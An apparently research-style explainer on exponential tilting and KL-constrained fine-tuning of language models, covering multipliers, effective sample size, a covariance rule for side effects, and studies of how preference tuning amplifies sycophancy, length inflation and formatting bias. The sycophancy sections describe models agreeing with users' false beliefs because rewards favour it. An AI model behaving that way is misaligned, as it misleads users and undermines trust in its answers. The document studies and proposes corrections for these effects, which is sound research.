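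Tallman and West suggest adjusting the multipliers with the Newton–Raphson algorithm, which divides the remaining gap by the feature's current variance. With several features, it multiplies the vector of gaps by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. The problem is convex, so the multipliers are unique if no feature is redundant. Including both "refuses" and "does not refuse" would make one of them redundant.

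Suppose F1 marks responses that contain a list and F2 marks those that contain a warning. Of the base model's responses, 40 per cent contain a list and 30 per cent contain a warning. The targets are 60 and 50 per cent.

| Response contains | Base probability | Factor before normalising | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 1 | 0.176 |
| List only | 0.3 | 2.46 | 0.324 |
| Warning only | 0.2 | 2.55 | 0.224 |
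| Both | 0.1 | 6.28 | 0.276 |

Newton–Raphson starts with both multipliers at zero. The first step gives 0.92 and 1.04, which produce rates of 60.2 and 52.5 per cent. The second step gives 0.900 and 0.937, which are correct to three decimals. The normalising constant Z is 2.276, so the relative entropy is 0.900 × 0.6 + 0.937 × 0.5 − log 2.276 = 0.186 nats.

Meeting each target separately would require multipliers of only 0.811 and 0.847, with relative entropies of 0.081 and 0.087 nats, or 0.168 in total. Meeting both together requires a larger relative entropy because lists and warnings rarely occur together in the base model, so making one more frequent tends to make the other less frequent.

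An auditor can also add constraints one at a time. Khalifa and colleagues prove that projecting the base model onto the first constraint, and then projecting the result onto both, gives the same distribution as projecting the base model onto both at once. In this example, the relative entropies of the two steps are 0.081 and 0.105 nats, which add up to 0.186. Khalifa and colleagues also say that the earlier multipliers can be reused directly, but here the multiplier for lists has to rise from 0.811 to 0.900 when the second constraint is added, so the old value is only a good starting point.

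For the same reason, a multiplier does not describe its feature in isolation. Fuller and colleagues point out that a target the base model already meets can have a non-zero multiplier. For example, keeping warnings at 30 per cent while lists rise to 60 per cent takes a multiplier of 0.08 on warnings. The size of a multiplier also depends on the feature's units. A multiplier of 0.01 per word changes the relative odds by a factor of 2.7 over 100 words.

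### How far the base samples stretch

Reweighting makes some samples count for much more than others. Tallman and West measure this effect with the *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals N when all N weights are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight. In the example with lists and warnings, 10,000 base samples have an effective sample size of about 6,900.

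Tallman and West give two forecasting examples that show how quickly the effective sample size can fall. Raising the three quartiles of a forecast total by 5, 15 and 20 per cent reduced it to about 70 per cent, while raising them by 15, 25 and 50 per cent reduced it to about 17 per cent.

For a yes/no feature with base rate s and target m, the remaining fraction is approximately

1 / [m²/s + (1−m)²/(1−s)]

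Reweighting a sample to raise the rate of a behaviour from 10 to 90 per cent leaves an effective sample size of 12 per cent of the original. West (2021), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, shows that this fraction approaches the base rate when the target is close to certainty. Reweighting is then no more efficient than discarding every response that lacks the behaviour.

The check only covers responses in the sample. If one response in 100,000 has the feature, a sample of 20,000 has an 82 per cent chance of containing none. In that case, no multiplier can raise the weighted average above zero. If the sample contains one such response, the whole estimate depends on it.

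### The first experiments with language models

Khalifa and colleagues brought this method to language models, using GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). They distinguish *pointwise* constraints, which every text must satisfy, from *distributional* ones, which set the share of texts with a given feature to a value between 0 and 100 per cent. *Hybrid* tasks combine the two.

With only pointwise constraints, the target is the filtered model and there are no multipliers to find. For the other tasks, Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000 samples from the base model and adjusted the multipliers by gradient descent until the squared distance between the averages and their targets fell below 0.01. This loose tolerance allows a single rate to miss its target by almost ten percentage points before training of the language model begins.

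In hybrid tasks, the multiplier for a 100 per cent requirement is infinite, and Khalifa and colleagues substitute a large finite value. Fuller and colleagues instead first remove the responses that fail the requirement from the base, then solve for the other multipliers on what remains. The order of these steps affects the result. Suppose every response in the earlier example must contain a list and half must contain a warning. Filtering first gives exactly 50 per cent warnings, whereas solving on the full base and filtering afterwards gives 44 per cent.

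The multipliers define the target, but they do not produce a model that writes text token by token. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a copy of GPT-2 to approximate the target. They sampled texts from a proposal model, weighted each by its target score divided by its probability under the proposal, and made the heavily weighted texts more likely. Whenever the trained model came closer to the target than the proposal was, they replaced the proposal with it. Replacing the proposal sped up training considerably, especially for rare features.

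Of the 17 pointwise experiments, nine required the generated text to contain a single specified word, four required any word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to assign the text a given label, such as "very positive". The single words ranged from "US", which appears in 7 of every 1,000 texts from the base model, to "amusing", which appears in 6 of every 100,000. The comparison methods included plain reward maximisation and PPO with a KL penalty.

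Plain reward maximisation soon satisfied the constraints but produced repetitive text far from GPT-2. The KL-penalised method achieved slightly more reward than the new method, but its samples were less varied. In the "very positive" task, two sentences made up nearly 8,000 of its 10,000 samples. The new method stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall, but its average constraint satisfaction was below 100 per cent.

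To find out why, Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2 and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". These are exact samples from the filtered model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them with ordinary supervised learning and held out 500 for validation. At the lowest validation loss, only 56 per cent of the new model's texts contained the word, and higher rates came with overfitting. Their training algorithm therefore cannot be the only cause of the shortfall, though a larger model or more data might have reduced it.

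The distributional and hybrid experiments started from a version of GPT-2 trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. The features were measured with simple rules: the share of female pronouns for gender, and word lists for professions.

| Task | Feature | Base (%) | Target (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 36.7 |
| Four professions | Art | 10.9 | 40 | 31.6 |
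| | Science | 1.5 | 40 | 20.1 |
| | Business and politics | 10.9 | 10 | 10.2 |
| | Sports | 19.5 | 10 | 11.9 |
| Women in sports | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 31.9 |
| | Sports | 17.5 | 100 | 92.9 |
| Women in art | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 36.6 |
| | Art | 11.4 | 100 | 88.6 |
| Women in business and politics | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 37.7 |
| | Business and politics | 10.1 | 100 | 82.4 |
| Women in science | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 28.8 |
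| | Science | 1.2 | 100 | 74.7 |

Every rate moved towards its target. The two reductions came close, but every increase fell short. A lack of samples is a poor explanation for the shortfall in the first task, since 20,000 base samples still have an effective sample size of about 5,500 when the target is 50 per cent women. It is a more plausible explanation for women in science, where only about 240 of the 20,000 samples would be about scientists.

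### What followed

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues made the training step more efficient by subtracting a baseline from each text's weight, which reduces the noise in the updates without biasing them. They tested the new version on ten tasks of the same three kinds. With batches of 256 texts, it took a million samples for half of the new version's texts to contain "amazing", while the original never reached half.

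They also argue that reward maximisation cannot express a distributional constraint, because a reward scores one text at a time. With a KL penalty, however, a reward can produce a target proportion if it is chosen for a particular base model. If 7.4 per cent of the base model's biographies are of women and β = 1, a reward of 2.53 for each such biography makes the optimal proportion 50 per cent. The same reward would produce 76 per cent from a base of 20 per cent, so the reward does not itself specify the target.

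Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) use this conversion deliberately in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*. One of their two methods estimates the multipliers from base samples and uses the weighted sum of features as a reward. The other skips the multipliers and penalises both the KL divergence and the squared gap between the averages and their targets. They applied the methods to proteins, images and text, with hundreds of constraints at once and models of up to nine billion parameters.

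In their simulations, estimation from base samples failed beyond about 30 constraints because the multipliers no longer existed, while the second method worked with up to 1,000. Finite multipliers exist only if the target vector lies inside the convex hull of the sampled feature vectors. Each extra feature makes that less likely, even when each target looks modest on its own. An auditor with a long list of behaviours may face the same problem and have to draw more samples, drop some features or accept approximate matches.

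### One average over all prompts, or one for each

GPT-2 wrote these texts without a prompt. With a chat model, "refuses 40 per cent of requests" could mean the average over a set of prompts or the rate on every prompt in the set. If only the overall average is constrained, all prompts share the same multipliers. Fuller and colleagues prove the equivalent result for patients with different characteristics. If each prompt has its own target, each needs its own multiplier, as with targets for average reward.

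Suppose two requests are equally common, and the base model refuses the first 1 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. The target refusal rate is 40 per cent.

| Constraint | Refusals, first request | Refusals, second request | Multipliers | Average cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on average | 3.2% | 76.8% | 1.20 for both | 0.08 |
| 40% on each | 40% | 40% | 4.19 and −0.41 | 0.60 |

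The first solution puts almost all of the new refusals where the base model already tended to refuse. KL-penalised training also uses one multiplier for every prompt, so rewarding refusals should raise the refusal rate most, in percentage points, on requests that the base model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The average refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts, so a test set with more requests of the second kind would show a higher rate for the same model.

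*Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares the two approaches in training by constraining the probability that Llama2-7b gives to refusals in a data set of safe and unsafe prompts. Constraints on the average made refusals of unsafe prompts more likely, but also made their probability vary more from one example to the next. Putting a separate constraint on each example produced a refusal rate of 99.8 per cent with a KL divergence of 0.15, although the model won only 45 per cent of comparisons with the base model on an instruction-following benchmark. The paper calls these constraints "pointwise" because there is one for each training example, whereas Khalifa and colleagues use the word for a condition that every generated text must satisfy.

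### Requirements that no finite list of averages can state

Separate constraints work for any finite set of prompts, but they cannot guarantee how a model behaves on every prompt a user might write, because the list would be endless. A constraint on the average across prompts does not give that guarantee either. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) describes the common formulation of safety, which keeps an expected cost within a budget. A model that always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, and never to the others, meets a budget of 1 per cent.

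Other requirements can't be written as moment constraints because they concern the model's probabilities rather than features of its responses. Entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, is the average of −log q(y|x), which is not a moment because the quantity being averaged changes whenever the model does. Suppose one model always gives response A and another always gives response B. Both have zero entropy, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.69 nats, so a requirement of zero entropy fails the coin-flip test. A minimum entropy passes the test but still can't be written as a finite list of moment constraints, so passing is necessary but not sufficient. With three possible responses, the distributions with at least 0.9 nats of entropy form a rounded region inside a triangle, whereas a finite list of moment constraints always gives a region with straight edges.

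Consistency between separate prompts cannot be written as a moment constraint either. A model that always answers yes to both a question and its paraphrase is perfectly consistent, and so is one that always answers no. The coin-flip model answers each prompt independently, so its two answers agree only half the time. The rate of agreement depends on products of probabilities from different prompts, so no feature of a single response can capture it. Treating the pair of answers as one long response would make agreement a moment, but the resulting tilt would make the two answers depend on each other, which a model answering the prompts in separate conversations cannot reproduce.

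How calibration is written as moment constraints depends on what the word means. Smith and colleagues use it for meeting moment targets in general. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses it for matching a known distribution. For the rolls of a fair die, that means six rates for one prompt. In the more common sense, a calibrated model is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. If the model states its confidence in words chosen from a few fixed levels, each level gives a conditional rate, so the list of rates is finite.

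If confidence means the model's own probability for an answer, calibration cannot be written as a moment constraint. Suppose the correct answer to one yes/no question is yes and to another is no. A model that gives both answers equal probability on each question is calibrated, and so is a model that is certain of the correct answers. A model that flips a fair coin to choose between these two gives each correct answer a probability of 75 per cent. It is underconfident, because the answers it gives 75 per cent are always right.

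## Predicting which other behaviours a tilt will move

In the earlier example with lists and warnings, raising the rate of lists from 40 to 60 per cent with a single multiplier also lowers the rate of warnings from 30 to 28.3 per cent. Most tilts have such side effects, and an auditor can predict them from base-model samples and the reward before any fine-tuning.

### The covariance rule

Let g be any feature of a response, such as a flag for agreeing with the user. The tilt multiplies each response's base probability by exp(λr)/Z, where Z is the base average of exp(λr). The new average of g is therefore E_a[g·exp(λr)]/Z, and subtracting the old average gives

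E_p[g] − E_a[g] = Cov_a(g, exp(λr)) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when responses with high values of g tend to have high rewards, with the highest rewards given extra weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. The rule holds whether or not anyone intended to reward the behaviour.

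When λ is small, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, and the change is approximately λ·Cov_a(g, r). For a yes/no behaviour with base rate s, this becomes

λ · s(1−s) · (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

Suppose the base model agrees with a mistaken user 20 per cent of the time, agreeing earns one unit more reward than correcting, and λ = 1. The first-order rule predicts a rise of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, to a rate of 0.36. The exact calculation divides a covariance of 0.275 by Z = 1.344, which gives a rise of 0.205, to a rate of 0.405. The approximation is too low because it holds the slope at its starting value. The average of g actually rises with λ at a rate equal to Cov(g, r) under the current tilt, which grows from 0.16 at λ = 0 to 0.24 at λ = 1.

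| Base rate | First-order prediction, λ = 1 | Exact rate, λ = 1 | Exact rate, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.27% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 60.0% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 40.5% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

The factor s(1−s) explains why very rare and nearly universal behaviours barely move at first. Reweighting can only shift probability between responses that have the behaviour and responses that lack it, and for these behaviours one of the two groups is almost empty. Shapira and colleagues point out that there is almost nothing to amplify when the base model gives the right answer whatever the user believes. But a rare behaviour does not stay rare as λ grows, and at λ = 5 one that started at 1 per cent appears in most responses.

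With several prompts, the auditor has to compute the covariance within each prompt and then average the results. If a reward model gives extra points to every response to a friendly prompt, and the base model agrees more often on such prompts, agreement and reward are correlated across the data set even though the extra points have no effect on the tilt.

An auditor can score one batch of base responses with the reward model and reuse those scores to predict changes in any number of features, including ones they think of later. The same rule works for best-of-n if we replace the weight exp(λr)/Z with n·F^(n−1).

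### When the direction reverses

For a yes/no behaviour, let m₁ be the average of exp(λr) under the base model among responses that have the behaviour, and m₀ the same average among those that lack it. The tilt multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀, so the behaviour becomes more common if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀. When λ is small, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups, but as λ grows, a few responses with very high rewards can contribute more to their group's average of exp(λr) than all the others in the group.

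Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of the change. Suppose, for example, that every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while a correcting response gets 4 one time in 20 and 0 otherwise. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.2. If 20 per cent of the base model's responses agree, that share rises to 23.8 per cent at λ = 0.5, returns to 20 per cent near λ = 0.82, and falls to 15.6 per cent at λ = 1 and 1.2 per cent at λ = 2. The first-order rule predicts 45.6 per cent at λ = 2.

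The reversal can also go the other way if a few agreeing responses receive exceptionally high rewards. An auditor who knows λ should therefore compare m₁ with m₀ rather than the two average rewards. At large λ, however, a sample may miss the rare high-reward outputs that determine the result.

### How annotators' choices become a reward for agreement

Annotators directly compare an agreeing response with a correcting one only in *mixed pairs*, which contain one of each. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response in each mixed pair and average them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly, this average equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses.

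A slight preference among annotators can cause a large shift in behaviour when β is small. If annotators choose the agreeing response in 60 per cent of every type of mixed pair, its reward is higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. With β = 1, this raises the agreement rate from 20 to 27 per cent. With β = 0.1, it raises the rate to 94 per cent, because the tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

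The percentage of comparisons that agreeing responses win is not a safe substitute for the average log-odds, because heavy defeats count for more in log-odds than narrow wins. Suppose four-fifths of agreeing responses beat corrections 70 per cent of the time, and the remaining fifth are absurd and win only 2 per cent of the time. Agreeing responses then win 56 per cent of comparisons with corrections, but their average reward is 0.10 lower than that of corrections.

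The equality also fails when the reward model fits the choices imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign is still right if the average log-odds are large enough relative to the fitting error, but this condition is strict. If all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the average error is 0.05, the average log-odds must exceed 0.56, which corresponds to a preference of about 64 per cent. The 60 per cent lean above would be too weak to meet the condition.

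Do annotators really lean towards agreement? Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each response validates the user in three sets of human judgements. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
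|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the lean towards agreement is legitimate, since a good response to a correct claim agrees with it. For mistaken claims, which are the ones that matter here, the size and even the direction of the lean depend on who judges the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model trained on data full of valid claims may still learn that agreement is good in general. It would then reward agreement with false claims because it generalises poorly, even if annotators reliably preferred corrections.

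Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might prefer agreement because it can seem more supportive or because they may share the user's misconception. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, so they conjecture, without testing it, that independent annotators would produce rewards that favour sycophancy less.

### The sycophancy experiments

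Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models, the largest with about seven billion parameters.

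The three reward models gave correction the higher average reward on most prompts, but favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. This share was similar across the models and slightly higher for the "are you sure" challenges. The overall effect of a tilt also depends on the size of each reward gap and on how often the base model already agrees.

They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a supervised model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. We would expect some such pattern from the mathematics, because the same reward model both divided the prompts and selected the responses. The test is informative mainly because the gaps predicted the direction of the change even though they came from responses that another model wrote under special instructions.

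A PPO-tuned version of the same supervised model was also more sycophantic than the supervised model. This supports the prediction less directly. Both models came from an existing open-source project, so the comparison cannot show that the measured reward gaps caused the increase.

The main weakness is that the candidate responses were generated with special instructions, while the covariance rule requires the base model's own agreeing and correcting responses, which may be milder. The instruction for agreeing responses was to support the user's stance and never acknowledge that it could be wrong, and the other instruction was to be factually accurate. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging or assertive style. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the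 model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in another variant the user suggests the correct answer.

Imperfect agreement detectors add further error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' fairly careful grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 responses. If a detector mislabels 8 per cent of the responses that agree and 8 per cent of those that don't, the measured change in the agreement rate is 84 per cent of the true change, so the rise of 20.5 percentage points in the worked example would be measured as 17.2.

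### Sycophancy across whole training pipelines

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy on three benchmarks at each stage of three open models' training. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The supervised models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-tuned ones.

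These results are compatible with the covariance rule, which allows changes in either direction and predicts small ones near the extremes. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, SmolLM3 scored 91.8 per cent before and after preference tuning, and a rate that high has little room to rise. Saturation can't explain the results on a benchmark of giving in to pushback, where the three supervised models scored between 51 and 61 per cent. A tilt has the most effect in that range, yet two of the scores fell after preference tuning. For those two models, either correction scored higher in the preference data or training did not follow the ideal tilt. The results are stronger evidence against the common assumption that most sycophancy comes from preference tuning than against the covariance rule.

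Two experiments that vary the training signal come closer to isolating a cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model using rewards from an automated judge. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and decreased it in others.

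*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic even though the preference data was neutral. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of that increase, while six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected responses produced at least as much as DPO. The contrast between the two sets of responses may carry a preference that no reader would notice in a single pair, so a model could become more sycophantic even if annotators did not favour agreement.

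### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also derive a way to stop preference tuning from increasing sycophancy. Among all distributions that agree with a false belief no more often than the base model does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the tilted model. This is a second I-projection, starting from the tilt instead of the base. Its solution is the tilt for a corrected reward, which subtracts a penalty from every agreeing response:

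penalty = (1/λ) · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

In the worked example, a penalty of 1 brings the agreement rate from 40.5 per cent back to 20, and the rest of the reward keeps its effect. Suppose half of the responses in each group are detailed, and detail adds one unit of reward in both groups. The tilt raises the share of detailed responses from 50 to 73 per cent, and the correction leaves it at 73. The corrected model diverges from the tilted model by only 0.095 nats.

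The penalty depends on the prompt and on λ. In the case where the direction reverses, it is 0.45 at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 1. Calculating it for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also give a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. That version keeps the average rate of sycophancy at its base value but allows the rate to rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

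They prove that the correction is optimal but do not test it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. Whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference tuning than a cruder one remains untested. Even a perfect correction would only keep sycophancy at the base model's level, and in the models Yang and colleagues studied, that was already most of the final level.

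The guarantee also covers only the agreement that the detector can find. Suppose a quarter of the base model's agreement is implied rather than stated, and the detector misses all of it. The correction holds detected agreement at its base rate of 15 per cent, but implied agreement rises from 5 to 12.3 per cent, so total agreement rises from 20 to 27.3 per cent.

A penalty is also a tilt, so it has side effects too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) compared 14,375 responses that eight models wrote to people who had described a conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Responses that endorsed the person were 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. If a base model has the same pattern, a penalty that cuts endorsements by 20 percentage points should lengthen the average response by about 25 characters.

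### Longer answers

Longer answers are the best-documented side effect of preference rewards. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tuned two Qwen3 models with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The reward came from a public preference model, and β was only 0.001. On a benchmark of difficult chat requests, the larger model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the smaller model's grew from 1,139 to 2,374.

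Quality scores rose along with length, but the gain in quality did not require the extra length. Li and colleagues tested a second reward that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to others for the same prompt. With this reward, the larger model averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8 on the benchmark, compared with 90.6 under the ordinary reward.

Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model on a Llama model with β = 0.02, and average length rose only from 192 to 204 tokens. A weaker tilt should have a smaller side effect, but other differences between the studies could also explain the smaller increase. Lamparth and colleagues started from a different base model and capped training responses at 256 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues allowed 4,096.

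Reward models can learn formatting preferences from very few labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a reward model whose training data included a few pairs that showed the same text in two formats, with one falsely labelled as better. Pairs favouring bold text made up 0.7 per cent of the training data, and pairs favouring lists made up 1.4 per cent. The model preferred bold versions 89 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent of the time. The covariance rule predicts that fine-tuning on such a reward will increase bold text and lists in any base model that sometimes uses them.

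Penalising length directly can make other behaviours worse. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to their reward, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. They attribute the damage to the penalty because training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, though they tested only one model and one reward. They suggest that confidence goes with brevity because short responses leave out expressions of doubt.

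One published correction estimates the effect of length on reward and subtracts it. Across all prompts in one benchmark, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, three of the four most recent reward models had a stronger correlation after the correction than before, now in favour of shorter responses. A tilt acts within prompts, so an auditor who checked only the overall figure would wrongly expect tilting by these rewards to leave response length unchanged.

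## What a tilt cannot reach

If a tuned model only produces outputs that the base model could already produce, it is the base model tilted by the log ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's. A model that answers in rhyme, a model with a hidden backdoor and a model that copies a stronger one are all tilts of their base models, so calling a tuned model "only a reweighting of the base model" rules out almost nothing. The description limits what the tuned model can be only once the reward, the features or the tilt strength is fixed.

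### Limits for a given reward

A response with probability zero under the base model keeps probability zero, whatever the reward. In practice, this limit mainly affects responses that the sampling settings rule out.

A bounded reward gives a stronger limit. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by e^λ, so those odds can change by at most a factor of e^(λR), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.1, the maximum factor is e^10, or about 22,000. An auditor who finds two responses to the same prompt whose log ratios differ by more than ten nats knows that this reward at this strength does not explain the tuned model. Long responses can easily exceed the limit. If training makes every token of a 2,000-token response 1 per cent more likely, the response's log ratio is about 20. At β = 0.001, the maximum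 factor is e^1000, which is too large to be a useful limit.

A tilt of any strength preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards. A tilt on several features does the same for responses that agree on all of them. Suppose 10 per cent of the base model's answers to a question are correct, and one correct answer in 100 uses an unusual method. Tilting towards correctness raises the 10 per cent, but one correct answer in 100 will still use that method, however strong the tilt. If the tuned model uses it in half its correct answers, something other than the correctness reward must be responsible.

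With a pass/fail reward, the strongest possible tilt gives the base model filtered to answers that pass. If 10 per cent of the base model's answers pass, a tilt can make a correct answer at most ten times as likely.

### Making a very rare response common

Suppose a response has a base probability of 10^−12 and every other response has the same, lower reward. To bring the rare response to a probability of one half, the tilt has to raise its odds by a factor of 10^12. The reward advantage multiplied by λ must therefore be log(10^12), or 27.6 nats. The divergence from the base model is

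0.5 × log(0.5/10^−12) + 0.5 × log(0.5/(1 − 10^−12)) = 13.1 nats

| Base probability | Reward advantage × λ (nats) | Reward advantage if β = 0.1 | KL from base (nats) | Average draws needed to see it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 2.8 | 1,000 |
| 10^−6 | 13.8 | 1.38 | 6.2 | 1 million |
| 10^−12 | 27.6 | 2.76 | 13.1 | 1 trillion |
| 6 × 10^−61 | 138.6 | 13.9 | 68.6 | 1.6 × 10^60 |

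The last row is a 200-token response in which every token has probability one half. The required reward grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, so when β is small, a modest reward advantage is enough for the ideal tilt to reach a trillion-to-one response. But the number of draws needed to find a response grows in proportion to the rarity itself, so a training run that samples 8 or 16 responses per prompt will almost certainly never see that response or reward it directly.

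The reward also has to distinguish the rare response from more common ones. If one in 1,000 responses sampled from the base model earns the same high reward, a response with base probability 10^−12 cannot rise above 10^−9, because the tilt multiplies the probabilities of all these responses by the same factor.

### Tilting again from the tuned model

Developers sometimes restart training with the tuned model as the new reference for the KL penalty. If the first round tilts by λ₁r₁ and the second tilts the result by λ₂r₂, the final model is proportional to

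a(y|x) · exp(λ₁r₁(x,y) + λ₂r₂(x,y))

When each round of tuning starts from the previous round's model, the exponents add, and the result is still an exponential tilt of the original base. Ten rounds with the same reward and λ = 1 are equivalent to one round with λ = 10. Responses with zero probability under the base still have zero probability after every round. Two responses keep their relative odds if they tie under every reward used, but a second reward model can separate responses that tied under the first.

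Repeated rounds of fine-tuning can move a model much further from its base than the sum of their separate divergences. Suppose each of six rounds multiplies the odds of the trillion-to-one response by 100. Its probability rises from 10^−12 to 10^−10 in the first round and reaches one half after the sixth. The divergences between successive models add up to only 1.7 nats, because the response is too rare in the early rounds to contribute much. The final model's divergence from the original base is 13.1 nats, the same as if a single large tilt had made the whole change. An auditor who adds up the divergences in the training logs would greatly underestimate the total shift.

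*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies a recipe of this kind called ProRL. ProRL is a long reinforcement learning run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It keeps a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference from which it measures divergence.

### What repeated sampling can show

The best evidence on how far training moves a model beyond its base comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, and the reward is pass or fail. Researchers measure *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1−s)^k.

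These runs reward correctness rather than what annotators like, so they are not preference tuning, and many of them have no KL penalty. But their pass/fail reward makes the tilt formula's prediction unusually clear. Wu and colleagues prove that an exact tilt towards correct answers cannot lower pass@k for any k. For example, if the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@256 is 23 per cent. A tilt with λ = 4.6 raises the success rate to 9 per cent and pass@256 to almost 100 per cent.

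The guarantee would not hold for a preference reward. Suppose 10 per cent of the base model's answers are correct, but annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one by one unit of reward. At λ = 5, the success rate falls to 0.07 per cent, and pass@256 falls from practically 100 per cent to 17 per cent. A preference-tuned model can therefore lose correct answers even when training matches the ideal tilt exactly.

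Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RLVR-trained versions. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six benchmarks. They ran similar comparisons on code and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

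The base models' success does not seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model gave at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23.

They conclude that the trained models' abilities remain bounded by those of the base model. The gains with one attempt fit a tilt towards correct answers, but the losses with many do not. In one of their runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell, whereas an exact tilt would have raised both. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, makes the same point and attributes the loss to training on finite samples, in which rare correct answers may never appear.

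The missing KL penalty doesn't account for the losses either. Even without one, every model that maximises the reward solves every solvable problem, so a model that loses coverage falls short of that optimum too. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, that β implies λ = 1,000, so the penalty hardly constrains the ideal model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stronger penalties. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that a KL penalty preserved diversity but somewhat reduced accuracy in a one-layer model that learns to find paths through a graph.

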